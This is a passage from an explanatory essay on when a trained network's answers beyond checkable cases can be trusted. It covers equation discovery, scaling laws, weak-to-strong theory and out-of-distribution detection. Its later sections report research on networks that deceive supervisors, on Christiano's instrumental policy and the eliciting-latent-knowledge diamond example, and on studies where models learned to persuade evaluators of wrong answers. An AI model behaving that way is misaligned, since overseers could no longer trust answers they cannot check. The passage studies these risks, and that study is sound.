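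The closest thing to a real test comes from chess. In a 2023 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of the positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions based on the same concepts. This suggests that a network's knowledge can be new to experts and still be learnable. However, the study counted a move as correct if AlphaZero preferred it. That was reasonable because AlphaZero was far stronger than any person, but nobody could use the same standard where the network's reliability was in doubt.

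### Laws that computers have found

Scientists have had more success in extracting equations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* traces this work back to BACON, a program by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues that looked for constant ratios, products and differences in tables of measurements. When two columns rose together, the program tried their ratio, and when one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. In its best-known example, BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law from a table of each planet's distance from the Sun, D, and the length of its year, P, both given as multiples of the Earth's.

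| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides one by the other. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is constant. The same constant holds for Uranus, which nobody had discovered in Kepler's time, but not for Jupiter's moons. Their constant is about a thousand times smaller because it depends on the mass of the central body. The table covers only bodies orbiting the Sun, so no program could learn this dependence from it.

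*Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) divides modern symbolic regression into three types. Some programs take a fixed list of terms and calculate how much of each is needed. Others build formulas from smaller parts, keep the better ones and modify them. Programs inspired by physics look for properties such as symmetry that let them split a problem into easier ones. AI Feynman, one of these, trains a neural network on the data to test for such properties. *Celestial Machine Learning* used it to find that the orbit of Mars lies in a plane and is best described from the Sun, and to find the orbit's equation.

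Searching for a formula for an entire solar system at once would take too long. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a way round this, using a network in which one component calculates the force between two bodies and the rest uses the forces to move them. The researchers trained the network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, planets and large moons, then applied symbolic regression to the force component alone. This produced a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravity. They also used the formula to re-estimate the masses, and a simulation based on the results closely matched the real orbits.

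The transformer in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* learned no such law, but its designers had built in far less than those of the 2022 network. The 2022 researchers built in the assumptions that forces cause acceleration, that two bodies pull on each other equally and in opposite directions, and that the laws are the same in every place and direction. They had supplied nearly all of Newton's mechanics except the formula for gravity. Similarly, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported in 2009 that they had found laws of motion without prior knowledge of physics, but three years later Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer showed that the scoring of candidate formulas had implicitly included Newton's second law.

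A formula is still valuable even with this help. In a 2020 study, Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained a network on a simulation of the universe to predict the density of clumps of dark matter from the matter around them. They extracted a formula from the network, then repeated both steps without the densest clumps and tested the network and the formula on those clumps. The table shows the average errors.

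| | Clumps like those in training | Withheld, denser clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from the network | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was worse than the network within the training range but much better outside it. The network had probably fitted details of the familiar clumps that didn't apply to the denser ones, and the short formula was too simple to fit them. This is only one case, and the researchers could choose to trust the formula because the simulation gave them the right answers. Still, it shows that a theory taken from a model can extrapolate better than the model. People can also inspect a formula before using it. For instance, anyone who read the force laws extracted from the transformer could see that most of them didn't depend on distance.

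Most of these programs need people to choose the quantities that may appear in the formula. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, published in August 2026, describes how a machine can invent concepts its designers didn't specify as an unresolved problem. In 2025 You-Le Fang and colleagues took a step towards this with AI-Newton. They gave it noisy data from 46 simulated mechanics experiments, including positions and times, but no concepts of mass, energy or force. It proposed its own concepts, kept those that made its laws simpler or more general, and arrived at Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravity. Its designers still decided how it would build and judge concepts, and they knew which laws the data contained.

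Systems built on language models have a different problem. The models were trained on physics textbooks, so they may recognise a famous law from the data. To prevent this, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues wrote 239 problems in 2025 by rearranging some known equations into unfamiliar forms and adding new terms to others. The best system found the correct formula for 31.5 per cent of them. Models have improved much since then, but the benchmark remains a better test of discovery than asking for Newton's law. In another 2025 system, Al-Khwarizmi, a language model only suggests which terms a conventional search program should consider. Textbook knowledge does no harm there, because the search program still checks each formula against the data.

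### Supplying the theory and learning the rest

People can also do the reverse, writing down the parts of a theory they trust and letting a network learn the rest. The engineers' embedded models work this way, except that the uncertain part is a simple formula. In 2019 Sam Greydanus and colleagues proposed Hamiltonian neural networks, which learn to compute a system's energy from data. The standard equations of mechanics then determine the motion, so the learned energy stays constant however long the simulation runs.

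The guarantee covers only the energy the network has learned, which may be wrong. Suppose such a network trains only on small swings of a pendulum, like those the students timed. It could learn a formula for the energy in which every swing takes the same time. A simulated swing of 90 degrees would then never gain or lose energy, but its predicted time would be too short, as it was with the students' simpler model.

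Another approach is to choose quantities that stay within the tested range when conditions change. Tom Beucler and colleagues did this in a 2024 study of what they called climate-invariant machine learning. Their networks predict how clouds and small air movements heat and moisten the atmosphere, effects that climate simulations are too coarse to calculate directly. Networks that used ordinary measurements as inputs and were trained on a cold climate made large errors in a warmer one.

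The amount of water in the air shows why. At 25°C, a kilogram of dry air can be mixed with at most about 20 grams of water vapour. Suppose a network trains on air no warmer than that. If the climate warms by 4 degrees, the warmest air will contain about 21 grams at 80 per cent of its maximum humidity, more than any air in the training data. But the training data does include air at 80 per cent, and whether a cloud forms depends mainly on how close the air is to its maximum. Beucler and colleagues replaced the amount of water with this percentage, and temperature with a measure of how strongly air near the ground tends to rise. They also rescaled the heat carried upwards by evaporation. With these changes, networks trained on the cold climate remained accurate in the warm one, in simulations from three atmospheric models.

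Researchers can check part of this in advance, without knowing any right answers, by comparing the range of each quantity in the two climates. If the ranges match, the network will at least receive familiar inputs. Matching ranges don't prove that the same input will have the same effect in both climates, so the researchers relied on their understanding of clouds for that. They tested the networks mostly on individual predictions, which is an easier test than running them inside a climate simulation, where each error affects the next step.

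NeuralGCM, a 2024 system from Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google, ran a neural network inside a simulation of the atmosphere. It calculated the large movements of the atmosphere from the standard equations and used the network for clouds and other small processes. It forecast the weather well and could simulate several decades of climate, but the researchers reported that it didn't extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The equations of motion are the same in a warmer world, but the network had learned about clouds only from the weather of recent decades.

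## Is there a theory of when a network's extrapolation will hold?

NeuralGCM's designers had no theory for predicting whether its neural network would still be right about clouds in a warmer climate. Such a theory would describe the network rather than the atmosphere. It would predict how the network behaves on a new input, given that input and the network's design and training data. It would also include limits beyond which its own predictions stop being reliable, as an effective theory in physics does.

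Nguyen points out that theorists of deep learning have one advantage over physicists. A physicist's equations may misdescribe the world, but a network consists entirely of mathematics and code, so the theorist and the experimenter study the same object. However, a network can have trillions of weights, and it learns from data too messy to satisfy the assumptions that make proofs possible.

A useful theory has to predict whether the network's output is right, not just what it will be, since anyone can find the output by running the network. Whether the output is right also depends on the subject, so the theory has to combine a claim about the network with a claim about the world. Lang and colleagues' theorem on coverage expansion does this, and it comes closer than most results to the problem of questions that nobody can label.

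### Mistakes that training would reveal

The theorem applies to the film reviews from the first section. Rules label the reviews in S, which contain "incredible" or "horrible", and give no label to the reviews in T. The theorem limits how often a model trained on S can be wrong on T.

Suppose the model wrongly classifies "A wonderful, moving film" as unfavourable. In Lang and colleagues' experiments, a review's neighbours are its paraphrases. One neighbour here is "An incredible, moving film", which the rules label as favourable. If the model gives neighbours the same label, it also classifies the paraphrase as unfavourable, which contradicts a training label. Training reduces such errors, so a model that fits its training labels well can't make many mistakes on T, provided that two conditions hold.

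One condition is robustness, meaning that the model gives most reviews in T the same label as their neighbours. The word-counting model that copies the rules fails this condition, because replacing "incredible" with "wonderful" changes its answer. The other condition is expansion, which means roughly that T borders on enough of S. Within each class, favourable or unfavourable, if any set of the model's mistakes makes up a share m of T, and m is larger than some small number q, then the neighbours of those mistakes must include more than a share c × m of the reviews that the rules labelled correctly. The same must hold for the model's correct answers on T and the reviews that the rules mislabelled.

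For example, suppose S contains 1,000 favourable reviews, of which the rules label 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, and c is 0.8. Suppose also that the model is robust everywhere and mislabels a share m of the favourable reviews in T.

- The mistakes border on at least 0.8m of the 900 correctly labelled reviews. The model is wrong on those too, which gives at least 720m disagreements with the rules.
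- The correct answers border on at least 0.8(1 − m) of the 100 mislabelled reviews. The model is right on those and the rules are wrong, which gives at least 80(1 − m) more.

The total is at least 80 + 640m. If the model disagrees with the rules on 120 reviews, then 640m is at most 40, so the model is wrong on at most 6.25 per cent of T. The calculation uses no true label from T. The condition about mislabelled reviews matters because it guarantees that the model corrected the rules in at least 75 of the 120 disagreements. Without it, all 120 could be the model's own mistakes, and the limit would be 16.7 per cent.

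The full theorem allows for reviews on which the model isn't robust. Let α be the rules' error rate on S, d the share of S on which the model disagrees with the rules, and r the share of T on which the model isn't robust. If d + r is less than c(1 − q − α), then

error on T ≤ (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) × r + max(q, (d − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))).

The table keeps α at 0.1, d at 0.12, r at 0.03 and q at 0.02, and changes only c.

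| Expansion c | Limit on the error on T |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 20.9% |
| 0.2 | 65.9% |
| 0.1 | None, because the theorem doesn't apply |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the guarantee is already useless when c is 0.2. The rows differ only in how closely the unlabelled reviews border on the labelled ones, and the model's fit to its training labels is the same in each.

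Earlier theorems of this kind required a model to give most inputs the same label as all of their neighbours. Few networks do, because some tiny change to an input nearly always changes its label. Lang and colleagues proved a version for models that give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours, but it assumes a somewhat stronger expansion condition.

They also tested the theorem on real film reviews, with a simple classifier that took its input from SentenceBERT.

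| | Unfavourable reviews | Favourable reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rules' error on S | 11% | 33% |
| Expansion towards correctly labelled reviews | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion towards mislabelled reviews | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Theorem's limit on the error on T | 37% | 33% |
| Worst actual error on T in five training runs | 16% | 29% |

Both limits held, and both were better than guessing. For favourable reviews the limit was close to the real error, although the rules had been wrong about a third of the time. But the published limits seem to assume that the model is robust on every review. With r set to zero, putting the measured values into a version of the formula that allows two rates of expansion already gives about 34 per cent for favourable reviews. For unfavourable reviews, the theorem would stop applying if r rose above roughly 2 per cent. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their search for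 the worst case of expansion is a heuristic and that their experiments are limited in scope.

### Which conditions can anyone check?

Suppose now that T contains questions nobody can answer. Some of the theorem's conditions remain easy to check.

| What the theorem needs to know | What somebody needs in order to measure it |
|---|---|
| How often the model disagrees with its weak supervisor on S | Only the supervisor's labels |
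| How often the model changes its answer between neighbours in T | Only the neighbours |
| How often the supervisor is wrong on S | True answers for a sample of S |
| How well T borders on S | True answers for samples of S and T |

The last row is the obstacle because expansion has to hold for sets of mistakes, and a person can't tell which answers in T are mistakes without knowing the right answers. Lang and colleagues proved that a finite sample is enough to estimate expansion, but their samples come with true labels.

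The condition also rules out by assumption the look-alike network of the fifth section, which is right on every question people can check and wrong on the rest. Suppose such a network is robust. If one of its mistakes in T had a correctly labelled neighbour in S, the network would be wrong on that neighbour too. But it makes no mistakes in S, so its mistakes in T have no such neighbours, and expansion fails. The theorem requires expansion for every model that training might produce, so it assumes that training can't produce a robust look-alike that is wrong on more than a share q of the uncheckable questions.

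It is sometimes clear without labels that expansion fails. If an argument is too long for anyone to judge, so are its paraphrases. No small change turns a category 5 cyclone into a category 2 one, and the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms forecast them badly. Defining neighbours more loosely makes expansion easier to satisfy but robustness harder. For example, a long argument could count as a neighbour of the same argument with a step removed. But removing a step can make a sound argument unsound, so a model that gave both the same answer would often be wrong.

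Later theorists have mostly explained how a strong model corrects its weak supervisor, which is an easier problem than coverage expansion. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) restates the limit for unlabelled inputs under the same expansion conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) continues a line of work that links the strong model's improvement to its disagreement with the supervisor. In the simplest case, errors are squared differences, the strong model could in principle represent the truth, and it can represent any mixture of two rules it can represent separately. Its error is then at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between them. If the supervisor's average squared error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the strong model's error is at most 0.06. Anyone can measure the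 disagreement without knowing the right answers, but it is much harder to know whether the model could represent the truth. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the source that supplied the training examples.

Other results show that the outcome can depend on when training stops. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes earlier work on simplified networks in which the strong model is much wider than the weak one. There, the strong model improves on its supervisor only if training stops early. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar effect in a small network with threshold neurons. When data are plentiful, the network first corrects its supervisor's mistakes but can then get worse if training continues. They note that most theory in this area covers only abstract frameworks or simpler models than theirs. Nobody has a comparable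 theorem for a full-sized language model.

### Forecasting the loss

Researchers have had more success using scaling laws to forecast a language model's loss from the size of the network and the amount of training data. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent.

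In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models with up to about 16 billion weights. They summarised the results in the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of pieces of text in the training data. Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published graphs and found that other constants fitted better, approximately

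loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

The table compares the two formulas. Its last two rows lie well beyond the networks that supplied the data.

| Weights | Pieces of text | Loss, 2022 formula | Loss, 2024 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.80 | 1.88 |

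The formulas differ in their constants and even in the lowest loss they allow any network to reach, but at a trillion weights their forecasts differ by only about 4 per cent. The rival rules in the first section differed by a factor of eleven after a much shorter extrapolation. Nguyen notes that researchers are still revising the exact form of the laws. The laws still work well for planning. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use them to design large training runs, and to spot a run that is going wrong when its loss departs from the forecast.

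We can forecast a network's loss well and still know almost nothing about whether it will get a particular answer right. Suppose one piece of text in a million is the last digit of a long multiplication. A network that guesses gives the right digit a probability of 10 per cent, and one that can multiply gives it 99 per cent. Learning to multiply therefore cuts the loss on that piece from 2.3 to 0.01, but cuts the average loss by only about 0.0000023. The two formulas in the last row of the table differ by more than 30,000 times that amount, so we can't tell from either one whether a network with a trillion weights can multiply.

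Biderman and colleagues cite recent work that extends such forecasts to some benchmarks, but they regard forecasting capabilities, biases and safety as an unsolved problem. They also mention a 2026 finding that a smooth overall loss can hide sudden improvements in individual skills, which researchers see only when they split the loss by type of example. Even when the training texts and their order are fixed, researchers still have to train a large network to find out reliably which passages it will memorise.

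### Very wide networks and straight lines

The other results that Nguyen says apply far beyond their origins concern a network's width, the number of neurons in each layer. The mathematics becomes much simpler as the width goes to infinity.

In one version of this limit, each weight changes only a little during training, because the network has so many weights that their small changes add up. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that, leaving aside the effect of its random starting weights, such a network's answer to a new input is a weighted sum of the answers in the training data. The weights in that sum depend on how similar the new input is to each training input. A theorist can calculate the measure of similarity from the network's design before training begins, so this theory does predict answers to individual questions.

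It also predicts how the network extrapolates. In 2021 Keyulu Xu and colleagues proved that the outputs of wide two-layer networks with threshold neurons quickly approach a straight line as the input moves away from the training range in any direction. With a single input, each neuron switches on or off at a threshold, so once the input has passed all the thresholds, no neuron switches again and the output stays on a straight line. A network trained on the squares of numbers from 0 to 5 will leave that range with a slope of about 10, so for the input 10 it will answer about 75 instead of 100. A network trained on doubling will answer about 20, which is correct.

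Xu and colleagues could therefore state two conditions under which extrapolation succeeds: the true rule is linear, and the training inputs cover every direction. This is almost exactly the kind of theory that the comparison with science calls for. But to rely on it, a user has to know that the true rule is still linear where nobody has checked. A network trained on a spring's stretch gives the right answer only until the metal deforms, and the theorem can't be used to predict when that will happen.

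This theory also omits much of what makes language models work, because their ability comes largely from the features they learn, and in the limit that Jacot and colleagues studied, training hardly changes what each neuron responds to. Greg Yang and others have worked out a different limit in which features do change. Their main prediction is how settings such as the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, should vary with the size of the network. In 2022 Yang and colleagues chose the settings for a network of 6.7 billion weights by experimenting on one of 40 million, and the large network did better than an earlier one of the same size. That is a long extrapolation, but it is about how to train a network, and we can infer little from it about what the network will answer.

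*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes the name "learning mechanics" for the theory it expects to grow out of results like these, with the hope that it will relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics does to biology. The paper builds partly on simple mathematical laws for large-scale quantities, like the laws that let physicists predict a gas's pressure without knowing where any molecule is. Similarly, a law could predict a network's loss without showing whether its answer to a single question is right, which is what someone needs to know when nobody can check that answer.

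### Can a detector give a warning?

A less ambitious alternative to a theory would be a test that detects when an input lies outside the training distribution. Nguyen's point that nobody has a universally robust test for this has mathematical support. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that, in several common settings, no method can learn from familiar inputs alone to recognise every possible kind of unfamiliar one. They added that the conditions that make detection impossible may not hold in practice, for example because only some kinds of unfamiliar input occur.

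The simplest detector treats an input as unfamiliar when the network's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any answer, is low. In 2023, Jingyang Zhang and colleagues compared many detectors on networks that sort photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. On images very unlike the training photographs, such as close-ups of textures, confidence scored about 0.85, and the best method that didn't require retraining scored about 0.96. On objects that resembled some of the thousand categories but belonged to none, confidence scored about 0.76 and the best such method about 0.78. A method that Kai Xu and colleagues published in 2024 raised the score on these harder images to about 0.81.

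A score of 0.78 is less useful than it sounds. If the detector's readings for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that score, set to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar images, would also flag about 71 per cent of the familiar ones. With a score of 0.96, it would flag about 20 per cent. These scores come from image networks. Detection is harder for large language models, because it is often unclear what their training data contained.

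Estimating how common an input is in the training data can fail to show whether the input resembles that data. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles to assign a probability to every possible image. The networks gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in the training data. The pictures of house numbers were simpler, and simple images can get a high probability without resembling any training example.

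Language models can also learn to estimate whether they know an answer, as Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022. The estimates were good on the kinds of question used in training and partly useful on others, but they were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task, meaning that the stated probabilities didn't match how often the models were right. So the estimates, like the answers they are meant to judge, can become less reliable on tasks unlike those used in training.

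Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not tell a user whether the network is right. Networks can be right about unfamiliar inputs, as they are about most new photographs, and wrong about inputs that seem familiar. A review by a horror fan uses ordinary words in ordinary sentences, so a detector that looks only at the text may not flag it, even though "horrible" has a different meaning there. A detector is most useful when people know in advance which changes matter, as Beucler and colleagues did when they compared the humidity of air in two climates.

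### How far do findings about networks carry?

People may not need a mathematical theory if what they learn from today's networks remains true of future ones. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, argued in 2022 that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far, even to networks with abilities that nobody had forecast. For instance, researchers discovered in 2013 that changes to an input too small for people to notice can change a network's answer. As far as Steinhardt knew, every network built since was vulnerable to these "adversarial examples", and the main partial remedy was always to train on them. He also pointed out that networks with more general training need fewer labelled examples to learn a task. Researchers noticed this trend around 2016, and it later led to models that learn from a handful of examples.

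Steinhardt argued from biology rather than physics, because physical laws have symmetries, such as holding equally in every place and at every time, and he saw no reason to expect the same of machine learning. In the mid-twentieth century, a group of biologists chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, although some of their colleagues doubted that anything so simple could teach them about complex organisms. The group's discoveries included the enzymes on which genetic engineering depends. One objection is that bacteria and people share ancestors, whereas nothing comparable connects one network to the next. Steinhardt had some sympathy with this, but replied that the biologists' success wasn't obvious beforehand and that the mechanism behind a trend often becomes clear only in hindsight. A reader pressed the objection further, saying that aliens who knew only a gut bacterium might conclude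 that people reproduce by dividing in two.

Steinhardt also predicted how well networks extrapolate. On a scale from 0 (random behavior on unfamiliar inputs) to 10 (exactly the intended behavior), he put networks at about 8 if their training data are diverse and they are very accurate on familiar inputs. Such networks could still make mistakes. One trained on American street signs might misread French ones, but it would probably ignore the text or treat the sign as the most similar American one. He claims that the network follows one of a small set of plausible rules, so a little more information is enough to pick out the right one. With eight candidates, for example, three well-chosen yes-or-no answers would identify it.

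The bracket networks in the third section fit this picture fairly well. They had mostly learned one of a few recognisable rules or something in between, and none behaved randomly. But training hadn't settled which rule a given network would use, and settling it would have required answers about the unfamiliar strings. Steinhardt recognised the same problem in a network that might learn to deceive its supervisors. They can't get the missing information from its answers, because a deceptive network answers as an honest one would while they are checking. He thought there was a good chance that interpretability tools better than those of 2022 could provide that information.

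His evidence is mostly about what networks have in common, such as a weakness they all share. Such findings can be very reliable and still leave a user unsure about one answer from one network, just as someone can know that all bridges of a certain type rust without knowing whether a particular one will hold a lorry today.

### Will the science arrive in time?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was much less hopeful when he wrote about the same gap in 2023. He wanted a science of artificial minds that could predict strange failures before anyone observed them, and he thought the field had largely stopped trying to build one. He gave three reasons to doubt that such a science would arrive soon enough to control systems more intelligent than people.

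One concern is that whatever helps people understand a network also helps them make it more powerful, probably sooner than it helps them make it safe. There is some evidence for this so far. Scaling laws and the theory of very wide networks are the clearest successes in predicting how networks behave, and developers use both mainly to build larger networks.

The second is that officials would find it hard to tell a real solution from a false one. Soares imagined one company pointing out that its model rarely uses bad language, another that its tests show no ability to deceive, and a third that its model acts submissively. He thought regulators could cope if several teams had competing theories and each had proved itself, for instance by writing by hand a program that does what a trained network does, or by predicting a network's weaknesses before testing it. Nanda and colleagues came close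 to meeting the first standard for a network that adds two numbers.

Third, a theory would have to work the first time it mattered. Bob may behave well as the pretend dictator of a town whose people can still remove him, but that is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. People could use a theory of cognition to design tests that resemble the real situation, but the resemblance would be only as good as the theory. Soares compared this to using Newton's laws to send a spacecraft to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. Before Einstein, the engineers would have had only small anomalies, such as the one in Mercury's orbit, to suggest that the laws might fail.

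One reader objected that Soares asked for too much, because to build a network that generalises well, people may need to predict only a few large-scale properties, not every step of its computation. This is a fair point, and the example of the locomotive that almost never leaves its rails supports it. But the objection doesn't settle which large-scale property would guarantee correct answers on questions whose answers people can't check, and the theories described above don't identify one that people can verify on such questions. Soares concluded that people should stop building more capable systems and look for another route to the future he hoped for.

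### Watching networks learn

Biderman and colleagues agree that the field is far from a scientific theory of AI, but they think it has wrongly focused on finished models. Researchers usually examine a model after training, and developers correct its faults then. The paper argues that a finished model is one point in a process, and that a science should explain why training produces the behaviour. That explanation could apply to every model the process produces, whereas an account of one set of weights may not apply to the next.

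Biderman and colleagues would measure progress by whether researchers can first predict a property of a model before training ends, then intervene when training is going wrong, and finally design training that reliably produces the property they want. They want predictions like the one Charles Darwin made in 1862, when he reasoned from an orchid's nearly 30-centimetre nectar tube that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found such a moth about four decades later.

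Research on memorisation comes closest to this. A team that included Biderman predicted that networks would be more likely to memorise text they saw late in training. The team's first tests found that order made no difference, but other researchers later confirmed the prediction with better methods. Partly trained copies of a network were also a better guide to what it would finally memorise than smaller, fully trained networks. Design, the most demanding ability, is much further off. Suppose developers want the share of women an image generator shows in each profession to match official statistics. Training it on images in those proportions doesn't work, and nobody knows which proportions would.

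Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make a related, more mathematical case in *You Are What You Eat*. They compare AI developers to chemical engineers, since both control the ingredients and can predict one result, the yield for the engineers and the loss for the developers. But unlike the engineers, developers don't know the exact properties of their product in advance. The paper argues that safety requires understanding how patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs, because networks that do equally well on the training data can behave differently elsewhere.

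Its main tool is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory describes a learner that starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and revises these by Bayes's theorem. For a group of settings that all implement roughly the same rule, the logarithm of the group's total probability after n examples is approximately, up to a constant that is the same for every group,

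−(n × loss) − (λ × log n).

The loss is the group's average on the examples, and λ measures how complex the rule is. Simple rules have a low λ because many nearby settings of the weights implement them. The score resembles Akaike's, except that here the penalty for complexity grows with the number of examples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intended rule has a λ of 50, and a simpler, wrong rule has a λ of 10 and a loss that is higher by 0.01. After 1,000 examples, the intended rule gains 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 units, from its better fit but loses 40 × log(1,000), or about 276, to its greater complexity, so learning strongly favors the wrong rule. The intended rule is favored only after about 43,000 examples. A network trained on fewer examples would have a slightly higher loss and extrapolate quite differently, even though every training label was correct.

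If a wrong rule fits the training data exactly as well as the intended one, more examples don't create a difference in loss, and the simpler rule's advantage grows with log n. If the wrong rule is simpler, it would win by a larger margin the more questions people checked. If it is more complex, the same formula favours the intended rule, so the theory at least identifies what the outcome depends on, which is the relative complexity of the two rules.

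Researchers can estimate λ for a rule that a network has already learned, but not for one that nobody has found, so they can't yet calculate beforehand whether the truth about a difficult subject is simpler, for a given network, than what its supervisors would believe. The formula also describes an ideal Bayesian learner, whereas developers train networks by making many small adjustments to the weights, which may not lead to the most probable settings. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite experiments on small language models in which the theory was still a useful guide to the order in which internal structures appeared.

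## In what ways is a trained model unlike a theory?

In 1904 crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Hans answer sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later showed that Hans was right 89 per cent of the time when the questioner knew the answer, and 6 per cent when the questioner did not. Questioners tensed while Hans tapped, then relaxed without noticing it when he reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop there.

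Astronomers never had to rule out anything like this. Mercury's orbit turned by the same amount each century regardless of what they believed, and an electron's charge doesn't depend on who measures it. A network is more like Hans, because training adjusts its weights until its answers satisfy whoever or whatever grades them.

Physicists also select theories, keeping the ones that pass their tests and dropping the rest. But Newton's law contains no description of the people who check it, so only by accident could it be right where they can check and wrong where they can't. A large network trained on human writing contains a great deal of information about what people believe and what persuades them.

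### Answers that satisfy the checker

Christiano's post on inaccessible information describes people who have a model that predicts what Alice will say and want it to tell them whether she is happy, which they can't check. They train it to answer checkable questions correctly and to give consistent, believable answers to the rest. The model would score well if it put its representation of Alice's thoughts into words. It would also score well if it instead worked out which answer would make the person training it happiest, which Christiano called the instrumental policy.

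The instrumental policy may be easier to learn than honest reporting. The marks depend only on things people can observe, so the model can already do the kind of prediction required, and training only has to add the substitution. The model would have to learn a new ability to put Alice's thoughts into words. A weak model would predict poorly what its trainers would mark highly, but Christiano expected the instrumental policy to score at least as well as honest reporting by the time models reached human level. It would score better wherever the truth looks slightly wrong to people.

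Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) stated the problem more exactly in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by operating a building full of machinery. The system's core is a predictor, which uses a camera's pictures so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system picks actions whose predicted pictures look good to people, but some pictures look good only because the actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict these pictures, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, so people add a reporter, a component trained to answer questions using the predictor's internal numbers.

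People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand, and this training could produce either of two different reporters. The direct translator answers from the predictor's representation of what happened. The human simulator uses only the pictures and actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. The table shows their answers to the question "Is the diamond still there?"

| What happens | Person's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
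|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsily taping a photograph over the lens | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake without being seen | Yes | No | Yes |

People can correctly label scenes like those in the first three rows. Both reporters give the same answers there, so the loss does not favour either one. If a scene like the last one gets into the training data, its label will be wrong, and training will penalise the translator for answering correctly.

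Even a few such labels can change which reporter the formula from the previous section favours. Suppose 2 labels in 1,000 are wrong in this way, and each reporter gives its answer a probability of 99 per cent. Each wrong label then adds about 4.6 more to the translator's loss than to the simulator's, so the translator's average loss is about 0.009 higher. Suppose also that the translator is much simpler, with a λ lower by 100. The formula then favours the translator up to about 130,000 examples and the simulator after that.

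If the labels contain no mistakes, whether training produces the translator or the simulator depends on the network's inductive bias. The simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning, so a penalty on computation might favour the translator. But the translator has to connect every human concept to the predictor's representation. This gets harder as the predictor becomes more complicated, while the reasoning that the simulator copies stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of favouring honest reporters and concluded that none was sufficient. They thought it sensible to install many independent cameras, but they didn't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than a powerful system found ways round them.

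People could instead refuse to rely on answers they can't check. Christiano thought this would have serious drawbacks. He compared people who did this to a company that makes every decision by running quick experiments on easily measured quantities, and so damages what it can't measure, such as the quality of its code and the goodwill of its customers.

### What training has produced so far

Pfungst exposed Hans by using questioners who didn't know the answer. Researchers can test a network the same way if they know the right answers and the people marking its answers don't.

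In a 2024 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to satisfy evaluators who had only a few minutes for each answer. The models got better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 points for programming problems. The instrumental policy would produce this result, though the experiment didn't show whether the models still represented the right answers internally.

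In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained a simple probe on the models' internal numbers to pick out the true answers. When "Bob" appeared, the best probe closed 89 per cent of the gap between the models' scores with and without the name. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it closed 75 per cent. So the models still represented most of the right answers while giving wrong ones. However, the researchers deliberately trained each model to answer both ways. A model that learned only to give answers its evaluators approve of might be less likely to represent the correct answers separately from the approved ones.

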